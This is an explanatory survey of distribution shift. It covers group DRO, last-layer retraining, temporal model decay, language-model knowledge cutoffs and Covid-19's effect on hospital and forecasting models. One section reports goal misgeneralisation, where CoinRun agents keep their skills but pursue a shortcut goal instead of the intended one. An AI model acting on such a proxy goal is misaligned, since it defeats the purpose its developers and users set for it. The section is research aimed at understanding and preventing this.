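The distinction affects what a developer can do. Under correlation shift, the training data may contain exceptions, such as the 56 waterbirds on land, and the developer can give them more weight. If the link is perfect in training, as in the first Covid-19 dataset, there are no exceptions to reweight. Under diversity shift, the training data doesn't overlap with some of the new data, so the result depends on how the model extrapolates. Dimitriadis and colleagues cut regions out of 40 datasets and found that a model made of smooth curves lost less accuracy in those regions than LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees.

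### Training for the worst group

Importance weighting requires a developer to know the new proportions. Sagawa and colleagues instead prepare for every possible mixture of the known groups, by minimising the loss under the worst one:

R(θ) = max_q Σ_g q_g · E_g[loss] = max_g E_g[loss]

Here E_g is the average over group g. The two maximums are equal because a weighted average of group losses can't exceed the largest of them. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), needs to know each training example's group, but not the group of a new case. It repeats three steps:

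1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply the weight of its group by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on that example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 each, their losses are 0.1 and 1.0, and η is 0.5. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.39 and 0.61, so training focuses more on the group with the higher loss.

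Group DRO can fail when a network fits every training example, because even the worst group then has little training loss left to reduce. Importance weights lose their effect in large networks for the same reason. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. A strong L2 penalty stopped the network from fitting every example. Ordinary training then fitted the other groups better than the rare one and reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.8%, compared with 86.7% for group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues describe group DRO without extra regularisation as no improvement, but on Waterbirds it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

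They also compared it with simple rebalancing, which draws examples from every group equally often. The table lists average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy for each method after tuning.

| Task and shortcut | Ordinary training | Rebalancing | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird, background | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA: blond or dark hair, gender | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
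| MultiNLI: whether two sentences contradict, words such as "never" | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Rebalancing achieved most of the gain on images, but on text it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Equal sampling doesn't produce equal losses when some groups are harder than others, and on MultiNLI it seems to have overemphasised the rare group and hurt performance on the others. The Waterbirds results may overstate performance, because the validation set used for tuning had balanced backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be noisier when rare groups are also rare in the validation set.

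The method also assumes that the distribution within each group doesn't change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy then dropped notably for most existing methods, including one that had slightly beaten the paper's own method on the original data.

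### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background has often learned features of the bird as well, but its last layer, which turns features into a prediction, gives the background too much weight. Developers can keep the rest of the network and refit this layer on held-out data, which takes little computation. In deep feature reweighting, the held-out data contain equal numbers of examples from each group, and only these data need group labels.

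Earlier researchers had found that refitting helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data, and called this a "free lunch". In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this by varying the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately in the training and held-out data. Refitting clearly beat ordinary training only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data.

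They attributed the apparent benefit of refitting to how the earlier experiments were set up. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the more balanced validation set. On CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments, a poor method of balancing the classes had weakened the original network, leaving more room for improvement. On MultiNLI, where the classes were balanced from the start, ordinary training gave better worst-group accuracy than any version of refitting.

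### When nobody has labelled the groups

Developers often don't know which groups matter, or can't afford to label them. They can instead balance the classes, which may also make the groups more equal, or use the model's mistakes to guess which examples belong to rare groups. Automatic feature reweighting, for instance, refits the last layer with each held-out example weighted in proportion to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct class. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.05 counts about 37 times as much as one with p = 0.95 from the same class.

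Hill and colleagues argue that both approaches work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. They conclude that last-layer methods without group labels can probably do no better than refitting with true group labels. Guessing groups from mistakes also has a weakness, since a mislabelled image looks like a rare case and gets a high weight too. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) instead penalises reliance on shortcuts in the network's internal features.

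Group DRO can help even when the group labels are rough. Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether a person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

Most of these comparisons use datasets with only four or six groups. *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) introduced a collection with 4,800 groups, made by redrawing photographs in different visual styles. Simple balancing and methods that use group labels remained competitive, but the methods' ranking changed as the number of groups grew. A ranking from Waterbirds alone is therefore weak evidence of how methods will rank in an application with dozens of groups.

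### The same failure in agents

An agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn a shortcut to its goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent keeps its skills after the shift but acts as if it had a different goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that this can happen even if the reward is specified perfectly, as it was here.

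Success rates can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since an agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing coins randomly in just 2% of training levels helped a lot. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them throughout the level. Such exceptions may be more effective here than in Waterbirds because the game can generate so many levels that even 2% of them is far more than 56 images.

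*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why rare exceptions in the training data may not be enough to prevent a shortcut. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. If the total reward in each level is between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward at most 0.01 below that of the best policy. Training that stops when the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible can therefore produce this mouse.

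Their remedy resembles group DRO. A second program looks for levels with high regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best possible reward, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so it trains on more of those levels. The researchers proved that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small margin of the minimum is also within that margin of the best policy under any new mix of levels. In their experiments, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, but didn't always find such a policy and sometimes still produced agents with the wrong goal. The approach also works only if developers can generate the exceptional levels and the reward is correct in them.

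## Gradual drift: how models age

A model that estimated flu cases from internet searches worked remarkably well in 2008, but in 2013 it predicted twice as many cases as there were. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives this as an example of a model that failed over time, though nobody had changed it.

Data can change over time in several ways. Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, distinguish four:

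| Form of change | Example | Value of old training data |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden: one state replaces another at once | An engineer replaces a sensor with one that has a different calibration | Misleading from that day on |
| Incremental: many small steps | A sensor slowly wears out and becomes less accurate | Falls steadily |
| Gradual: the old and new states alternate for a while | A reader of property news loses interest in houses and turns to holiday homes, but keeps going back to houses | Still useful during the transition |
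| Recurring: an earlier state returns | A fashion comes back | Rises again |

The last column follows from the definitions and is not part of the survey. Gama and colleagues add that a single odd reading is not drift, and that real data often mix several forms. Most other researchers use "gradual" for any slow change, including incremental drift.

### Drift matrices

One score on "later data" can't show how fast a model ages. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, use a table called a temporal drift matrix. They divide the data into periods, train a model on everything up to each period, and test each model on every period. Here is an invented matrix for a spam filter:

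| Trained on data up to | Tested on 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | **95%** | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| 2022 | 94% | **95%** | 90% | 85% |
| 2023 | 94% | 94% | **94%** | 90% |
| 2024 | 93% | 94% | 94% | **94%** |

The diagonal, in bold, gives each filter's accuracy on held-out messages from the last year of its training data. Cells to its right give accuracy on future messages, and cells to its left give accuracy on older ones. Holzinger and Colletti define decay as the average of the diagonal minus the average of the cells to its right, which here is 94.5 − 87.0 = 7.5 percentage points.

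That average combines gaps of one, two and three years. The filters average 90.3% one year ahead, but the only filter tested three years ahead scores 80%. A company that retrains its filter every January should care mainly about the one-year average. With a century of data, many cells test a model decades after its training, so the overall average can look much worse than any result the company would see.

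### How much accuracy models lose

Yao and colleagues trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones in six tasks. These are the results for ordinary training:

| Task | Score in the training period | Score afterwards | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of students in school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 18.5 |
| Death in hospital (AUROC × 100) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 11.7 |
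| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 9.0 |
| Subject of a scientific paper, from its title | 53.8% | 45.9% | 7.8 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 4.0 |

The average loss is 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original score, although the abstract gives 20%. The test periods also differ greatly in length. The portrait model was trained on pictures taken before 1970 and tested on more than 40 years of later ones, while the satellite test covered only 2016 and 2017.

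These figures don't measure how common ageing is, because Yao and colleagues chose datasets with large, gradual drops in performance. Accuracy also doesn't always keep falling. The portrait models did better on pictures from 1991–1996 than on those from 1981–1986, perhaps because some older styles had returned or the later pictures were easier to classify.

Many benchmarks can't detect ageing. When data is split at random, a model tested on a case from March may have trained on cases from April, which it wouldn't have in real use. *TabReD* (2024) found 53 existing datasets of tabular data, such as customer records, that might contain drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 had the timestamps needed to split them by date. *TabReD* therefore introduced a benchmark in which every dataset has timestamps and the test cases come after the training cases.

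*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models age even when the data seem stable. The researchers took 32 datasets on weather, hospital delays, flight delays and share prices, and made sure that the outcome never changed abruptly. They then simulated thousands of deployments. Each time, they trained a model on data from the year before a random date, waited for a random interval, and divided the model's mean squared error then by its initial error. They paired each dataset with four standard types of model, and the model got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairings.

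Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed flat for a year and then rose sharply. In some cases the median error remained low but the spread widened, so a user who checked only the median would have missed the change. On one dataset, a neural network started to fail after a good first year while a linear model stayed accurate. The ratio of errors can sound more alarming than it is. If a model starts out explaining 90% of the variance in the outcome, it still explains 80% after its error doubles.

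A fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, so it can't rise unless that distribution changes. Vela and colleagues' conclusion that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift alone can't explain therefore can't be literally true. Their results do support the narrower conclusions that a smooth plot of the outcome is no evidence that a model is safe, and that the same change can badly degrade one model and leave another unaffected.

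### Which models age fastest

Holzinger and Colletti compared 21 image models on American school portraits from 1905 to 2013. Convolutional networks, which build their predictions from small local patterns, scored about 92.8% on portraits from the training period but lost about 14 points on later years. A small multilayer perceptron, which treats the pixels as a flat list, started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points.

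Their explanation is that the details that best separate the classes in one period are also the first to go out of date. Maps of the most influential pixels fit this explanation. When the training data ran to 1970 instead of 1950, the convolutional network relied mainly on two small spots at the eyes, while the simple network still used the whole frame, including the background.

The simple network also started closer to the 50% accuracy that guessing gets on this task. The convolutional network lost about a third of its advantage over guessing (13.9 of 42.8 points), and the simple network lost a slightly larger share (7.1 of 19.3). On average, the convolutional network was still far more accurate on later years, at about 79% compared with 62%. Its lead disappeared only at the longest gaps, where every model's accuracy was close to 50%.

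The pattern was similar for Amazon reviews, where the models predicted a star rating from the text. Recurrent networks, which read the words in order, had the lowest error at first, but their error grew the most. Their average error on future reviews was still lower, at about 0.82, compared with about 0.84 for a network that ignored word order. A developer choosing a model should therefore compare expected accuracy over the time until the next retraining, rather than decay alone.

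On scientific papers, most types of model lost only about 3 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), from a starting level of 97 or 98. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to RoBERTa, a pretrained language model that supplied the text features for most of the models they compared and had already learned the vocabulary of later years. A model "trained up to 2005" was therefore using features from a 2019 network, and a real model from 2005 would probably have aged faster. The same applies to the pretrained image networks in the portrait experiment, which lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

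Education data also suggest that complex models can age faster. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* tested models that predict whether a student will get the next exercise right, using data from five school years. One of the simplest models, with about 2,000 parameters, had the smallest drop in AUROC over the period, about 0.03. An attention-based network with 12.4 million parameters dropped by about 0.17. Size can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller attention-based network with 263,000 parameters declined faster than a recurrent network with 734,000. The data start in the 2019–20 school year, so the pandemic may have caused some of the change.

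### When later data are harder

Accuracy can fall even if a model hasn't aged, because later cases may be harder for any model. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, argue that researchers often overlook this. They compare the old model with a fresh one:

transfer ratio = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

Here A(t, τ) is the accuracy on period τ of a model trained on period t. The ratio is a cell of the drift matrix divided by the diagonal cell in the same column. The spam filter from 2021 has a ratio of 80/94 = 0.85 in 2024. If the filter from 2024 had scored only 84%, the ratio would have been 0.95, and most of the older filter's 15-point drop would have come from harder spam.

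On the school portraits, one model trained around 1970 had 99% accuracy at the time but only 77% on later years. That was still about 90% of the accuracy of freshly trained models, which implies that those models got about 86%. By this estimate, about 13 of the 22 lost percentage points came from harder pictures and about 9 from the model's ageing. Men's and women's portraits did seem to become harder to tell apart, since the two groups increasingly overlapped in a plot of the image features.

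Iovine and colleagues conclude that difficulty explains most of the drop, but a score of 90% makes the rest look smaller than it is. The old model was wrong 23% of the time and the fresh ones 14%. The score is the old model's accuracy divided by the fresh models' accuracy, so random guessing between two equally common classes would still score 58%. The fresh models are also an imperfect standard, because a year with few training pictures produces a weak fresh model, which makes the old one look better.

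The objection is weaker for satellite images, where a model trained in the ordinary way kept only about 75% of the accuracy of fresh models. Harder images therefore can't be the main cause of the drop. Yao and colleagues also trained models on earlier and later data together, and concluded that the shift caused the drops in their benchmark.

Iovine and colleagues also report that most methods last about six years on satellite images before the decline becomes statistically evident. This number largely reflects how they measured it, because they followed each model for six years and recorded a 7 if it had not crossed the threshold by then. For one method with an average of 6.4 years, models from eight of the ten starting years did not cross it in that time.

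### Language models and the changing web

Large language models learn mostly from web pages, many of them years old, but answer questions about the present. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) examines three large text collections that developers use for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. All three come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and start in 2013.

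In each collection, documents grew longer and easier to compress over the years. The mix of topics, the proportions of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and the average meaning of the documents (as measured by another language model) moved further and further from their 2013 values. In one collection, the change in average meaning was about as large as the difference between two separate collections in 2013.

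Part of this drift comes from how the archive collects pages. The sharpest yearly change in topics was in 2017, when Common Crawl started to include many more websites. AI-written text increased sharply after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but the other trends had started long before. A model's training data change whether the web itself changes or only the archive's sample of it does.

To find out whether the drift matters, Thomas and colleagues pretrained a separate model with 411 million parameters on each year of each collection. They measured the excess loss:

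ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

L(s, t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s. Subtracting L(t, t), the error of a model trained on year t itself, gives the excess loss. This removes differences in how hard each year's text is to predict, including any tendency for later text to be harder. The excess loss was smallest for neighbouring years and grew smoothly with distance. It was also larger when an old model predicted newer text, as deployed models have to, than when a new model predicted older text. This is probably because people keep writing about past events, while text from 2014 can't mention events from 2020.

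### Scores that rise and fall

A trained model's benchmark score depends on the dates of the questions, but it can rise or fall as the questions get newer. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without web access. On StreamingQA, a set of questions about news articles, scores were higher for newer articles. On SCIDOCA, in which a model must match papers to the missing citations in a paragraph, scores were lower for newer papers.

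The rise on StreamingQA must reflect the questions themselves or how well the training data cover each year. It can't be the result of a model getting better with age, because StreamingQA's articles end in 2020 and GPT-5.6 came out in 2026. The fall on SCIDOCA could have similar causes. For example, the task gets harder if papers have longer reference lists, because the model has more candidates to choose from.

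Whether scores are rising or falling, an average over all past years is a poor guide to next year's score. Suppose a model scores 60%, 64%, 68% and 72% on questions from four successive years, then 75% on questions from the fifth. The average of the first four scores is 66%, which is 9 points off the fifth, while the fourth-year score is only 3 points off. If the scores had fallen by the same amounts, the errors would have been the same size.

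Thomas and colleagues tested this with 19 open models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, on 12 dated datasets covering medicine, finance, law, patents, computer security and other fields. They predicted each model's next score from its earlier ones. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Prediction | Next year | Next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all past scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
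| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Exponential smoothing, which gives recent scores more weight | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using the latest score cut the error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. The error fell by about one point or less, except on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, where it fell from 15.5 to 8.5 points. Smoothing helps more with monthly scores, presumably because each month has fewer questions, which makes its score noisier.

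A one-point gain can still matter to someone choosing between similar models. On a task that sorts scientific papers by subject, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B had the best historical average in all 11 test years, but Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning performed best in 10 of them. Across the yearly comparisons, the time-aware methods roughly halved the number of choices that lost more than two points of accuracy.

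The latest score was worse than the historical average for choosing a model each month, even though it predicted scores better. Much of its advantage in prediction came from reducing errors that all models shared. If next month's questions are harder for every model, predicting the drop in scores improves every forecast but doesn't change which model is best. Once Thomas and colleagues removed these shared errors, the latest score's advantage shrank from 19.8% to 3.3%, while Chronos-2 kept an advantage of 23.3%.

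Recent training data often help too. Thomas and colleagues adapted a language model to classify the causes of software vulnerabilities, using a fixed number of labelled examples. Drawing all the examples from the latest year rather than from all earlier years raised accuracy in the following year by 2.6 points on average. In pretraining, using only the last five years of web text usually gave better predictions of the next year's web pages and medical abstracts, but made no clear difference for arXiv papers. Thomas and colleagues suggest using less old data rather than none, because it still contains useful information.

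### Knowledge cutoffs

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end. The date a developer declares can be a poor guide to what the model knows. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have reliably answered beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death. They graded each answer from 0 to 2 and used an algorithm to find the dates at which the average grade dropped.

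| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected drops |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 |

Claude Sonnet 4 averaged a grade of 1.25 before its first drop, 0.93 between the two drops and 0.05 after the second. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such steps may come from separate stages of training. A low grade can reflect caution as well as ignorance, since Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% after its drop, so it gave many more wrong answers. Asking a model for its cutoff doesn't help much either; Grok-4, for example, gave a date a year too early.

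Models' medical knowledge seems to decline more smoothly. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about treatment guidelines that had changed, with both the current and an outdated recommendation among the options. Accuracy was lower for newer guidelines, and it fell roughly linearly by year, with no sharp drop at the training cutoff. One explanation they offer is that fewer documents discuss a new guideline than an established one. If so, a model's knowledge of the last few years before its cutoff is already sparse. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the outdated one 15% of the time.

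Performance can drop after the cutoff even if the world hasn't changed, because a model may have memorised older test questions from its training data. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, tested this by writing two kinds of question from the same mathematics and physics papers. They made fill-in-the-blank questions from the abstracts, and used a language model to turn theorems into problems that took several steps to solve.

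On the fill-in-the-blank questions, three models did between 0.7 and 2.3 points worse on papers published after their cutoffs. There was no such drop on the rewritten problems, where eight models did 2.2 points better on average. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model reword older LiveCodeBench problems without changing the solutions, the clear drop that earlier researchers had found for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. On questions about events from Wikipedia, rewording only reduced the drop for GPT-4o-mini from 7.6 to 5.0 points, which makes sense because rewording a question can't help a model whose training data didn't cover the event.

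They also examined 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. A method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer ranked the right paper first for 31 of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 7 of the rewritten ones. Memorised wording therefore seems to inflate scores on old questions that closely copy their source. A developer who mistakes this for ageing might retrain a model whose ability to solve new problems hasn't changed.

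Memorisation doesn't explain every trend, though. Thomas and colleagues repeated their LiveCodeBench analysis using only problems from after each model's cutoff, which the models could not have memorised. The latest score still predicted the next one 39% better than the historical average did, so scores were changing on these problems too, probably because some months' problems were harder than others.

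### Six clinical models at two hospitals

Slow change in a hospital can affect one measure of a model's performance but not another. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues built models to predict delirium, sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. They trained the models on data up to 2017 at one hospital and 2018 at the other, then tested them on each later year up to 2021.

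AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models. For kidney injury at one hospital, for example, it was 0.898 in 2020 and 0.907 in 2021. Calibration changed for delirium and sepsis but not for kidney injury.

The labels may be part of the reason. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues identified kidney injury with standard clinical criteria, but took delirium and sepsis from the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign at discharge. If staff start to use a code more often, recorded cases rise even if patients are no sicker. Delirium and sepsis also occurred in only 1% to 2% of cases, compared with 16% to 23% for kidney injury, so chance affects their calibration more.

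To see whether the changes mattered for treatment, the researchers calculated net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. If doctors act on any risk above 10%, nine false alerts cancel out one correct alert. Net benefit did not differ significantly between years at the thresholds of interest. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have missed the change in calibration, but retraining the models after every such change would not have corrected any measurable loss of usefulness.

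## Sudden shocks: what the Covid-19 pandemic did to deployed models

On 18 February 2020, electricity demand in the Boston area rose and fell through the day much as it had on the same date in 2019. Demand on 20 March 2019 had two clear peaks, but on 20 March 2020, five days after Massachusetts began to issue stay-at-home orders, it was almost flat, with a small peak in the early evening. Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) compare these four days in *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* because all were weekdays with similar weather. Forecasting models rely on the weather, the calendar and past demand, so they could not have predicted the change.

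When drift is slow, a developer can retrain on a schedule because last month's data still mostly match current conditions. After a shock, nearly all the available data describe conditions that no longer hold. Several parts of the joint distribution can also change in the same week, so a correction that relies on one of them staying fixed may fail. Nobody knows how long the change will last, so a model retrained for a lockdown may be wrong again when the lockdown ends.

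The pandemic changed different parts of the distribution for different models:

| Prediction | What changed in 2020 | Part that moved |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis in hospital patients | Hospitals cancelled planned operations and admitted people with a new disease | Inputs; possibly the rule |
| Death after surgery | Patients were older and fewer had routine operations | Inputs; possibly the rule |
| Admission from an emergency department | Doctors admitted a larger share of patients | Outcome frequency |
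| Infection caught in hospital | Hospitals opened Covid-19 wards and took stricter precautions | Inputs; possibly the rule |
| Electricity demand | The same weather on the same weekday led to lower demand | Rule |
| Loan default | Unemployment rose, and lenders let borrowers pause payments | Inputs and rule |
| Whether a shop has an item | Customers stockpiled and shelves emptied | Outcome frequency and rule |
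| Translation of a post | People started using new words | Inputs |

### Sepsis alerts in 24 American hospitals

Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff when a patient may have sepsis. In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked whether the number of alerts had risen. They applied the same alert threshold at hospitals in four health systems, counted at most one alert per patient per day, and lined up the hospitals' counts by the date of their first Covid-19 case.

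| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| First case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%. Cancelled operations explain part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert, because patients who come in for planned surgery are usually healthier than others. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%.

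The drop in patient numbers can't explain why the total number of alerts rose. Most of the increase in alerts came after the second week, when most of the drop had already happened. Over the next three weeks, the number of patients fell by another 5% and the number of alerts rose by 44%. The remaining patients must have been sicker, or at least the model must have rated them as sicker.

Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so their counts show that the inputs changed but not whether the model got worse. More than a quarter of hospitalised Covid-19 patients in the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many of the extra alerts may have been for patients in danger. But even a correct alert could be unhelpful, because hospitals had mostly designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and Covid-19 is viral.

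### Deaths after surgery in Munich

In *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024) at a Munich university hospital measured the accuracy of models that used information available before an operation to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. They produced 269 models from the records of 102,666 surgical patients from June 2014 to December 2019, using software that automatically trains many models with different settings.

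| | Held-out fifth of 2014–2019 | January–March 2020 | April–May 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | about 20,500 | 4,802 | 2,251 |
| Deaths | about 167 | 49 | 22 |
| Mean AUROC | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Mean AUPR | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.07 |

Between early 2020 and the first wave, the models' mean area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) fell by about two thirds. They had become worse at ranking the patients who died above those who survived. A lower death rate can also reduce AUPR, but the rate was about 1% in both periods.

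The size of the drop is less certain. The mean AUPR was only 0.12 on the held-out data from 2014–2019, which contain far more deaths, and the first-wave figure is about 40% below that. Early 2020 may have been unusually easy to predict, either by chance or because staff had started to keep fuller records. The anaesthetist's rating of how ill the patient was, for example, was missing for 30% of patients in the training period but only 16% in early 2020.

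Kagerbauer and colleagues also tested all 269 models on the same 22 deaths. They report p-values below 0.001, but their test treats each model as a separate observation. The result therefore shows that the drop was consistent across models, but gives little evidence about whether it would recur with another 22 deaths.

Kagerbauer and colleagues attribute the drop mostly to covariate shift. The median age rose from 56 to 58, and the share of obstetric cases rose from 19% to 25%. They also suspect concept shift, because the models that did best during the first wave relied on different inputs from those that had done best before it. This is weak evidence, because with only 22 deaths, which of several hundred models does best depends largely on chance. The death rate may also have changed. With 22 deaths among 2,251 patients, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%.

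The researchers also tried three ways to make the models more robust in advance:

- They multiplied the input values of older cases by a smaller number, so that a case from day n of the 2,040 days counted as n/2,040 of its real value.
- They trained only on the last months of 2019, from June onwards.
- They rescaled each numerical input to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

None of the methods prevented the drop, which is unsurprising because the newest training data were still from 2019 and no method added information about the pandemic. The first method altered the patients' recorded ages and blood values, so it isn't importance weighting.

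### Retraining on the first wave

An earlier paper by the same group, *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023), tested whether retraining would have helped. It compared two XGBoost models on later patients, one trained on data up to March 2020 and the other on the same data plus the first wave.

| | April–May 2020 | June–September 2020 | October 2020–May 2021 | June–October 2021 |
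|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the period | 22 | 61 | 125 | 65 |
| AUPR, old model | 0.074 | 0.150 | 0.177 | 0.118 |
| AUPR, retrained model | (in its training data) | 0.052 | 0.174 | 0.136 |

In the summer after the first wave, the retrained model had about a third of the old model's AUPR. Andonov and colleagues conclude that updating a model too early can make it noticeably worse if the change is only temporary.

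The comparison is weak evidence. First-wave patients made up only 2% of the retrained model's training data, so it would be surprising if they had made the model so much worse. The two models may also have been tested on different patients. At its chosen threshold, the retrained model predicted 46% of the summer's deaths (95% confidence interval 19% to 75%). Those figures are consistent with 6 deaths predicted out of 13, although 61 patients died in that period. The old model's figures, 67% (54% to 79%), are consistent with 41 out of 61.

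The reported intervals for AUPR are narrow, at 0.041 to 0.066 for the retrained model and 0.141 to 0.159 for the old one. Their widths match a formula that counts every patient as an observation, but the precision of AUPR depends mainly on the number of deaths. Putting 13 and 61 deaths into the same formula gives intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.39 and 0.08 to 0.26, and the second lies entirely within the first.

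Andonov and colleagues also trained neural networks, and again the retrained version did worse in the summer than the old one (0.041 against 0.160). But the retrained network had already scored only 0.080 on held-out data from its own training period, compared with 0.187 for the old one, so it was a poor model from the start, for reasons that may have nothing to do with Covid-19.

There is stronger evidence that the old model recovered. Its AUPR rose without any changes to the model, from 0.074 in the first wave to 0.150 in the summer and 0.177 in the second wave, compared with 0.144 before the pandemic. By then, hospitals had resumed planned operations, and the mix of patients was again similar to that in the model's training data.

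A shock that changes how common the outcome is can move a model's scores in opposite directions. Andonov and colleagues describe another team's model, which predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit. When the pandemic began, its AUROC fell but its AUPR rose, because the admission rate had risen markedly. A hospital that monitored only AUPR would have thought the model had improved.

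### An infection model and its data pipeline

Another hospital model, at the University of Michigan, ranked patients by risk about as well during the pandemic as before it. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) studied this model, which predicts which patients will catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals and infects the gut. They trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017, then ran it daily on current patients from July 2020 to June 2021 without showing doctors the results.

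Deploying a model changes the source of its data as well as the time period. Researchers usually train on a data warehouse, which receives records between a day and a week late, after staff have corrected and completed them. A live model needs current data, so Ötles and colleagues built a second pipeline with a delay of less than eight hours. To separate the effect of time from the effect of the pipeline, they later extracted the same 2020–21 patients' records from the warehouse and ran the model again.

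| | 2019–20, warehouse | 2020–21, warehouse | 2020–21, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 |

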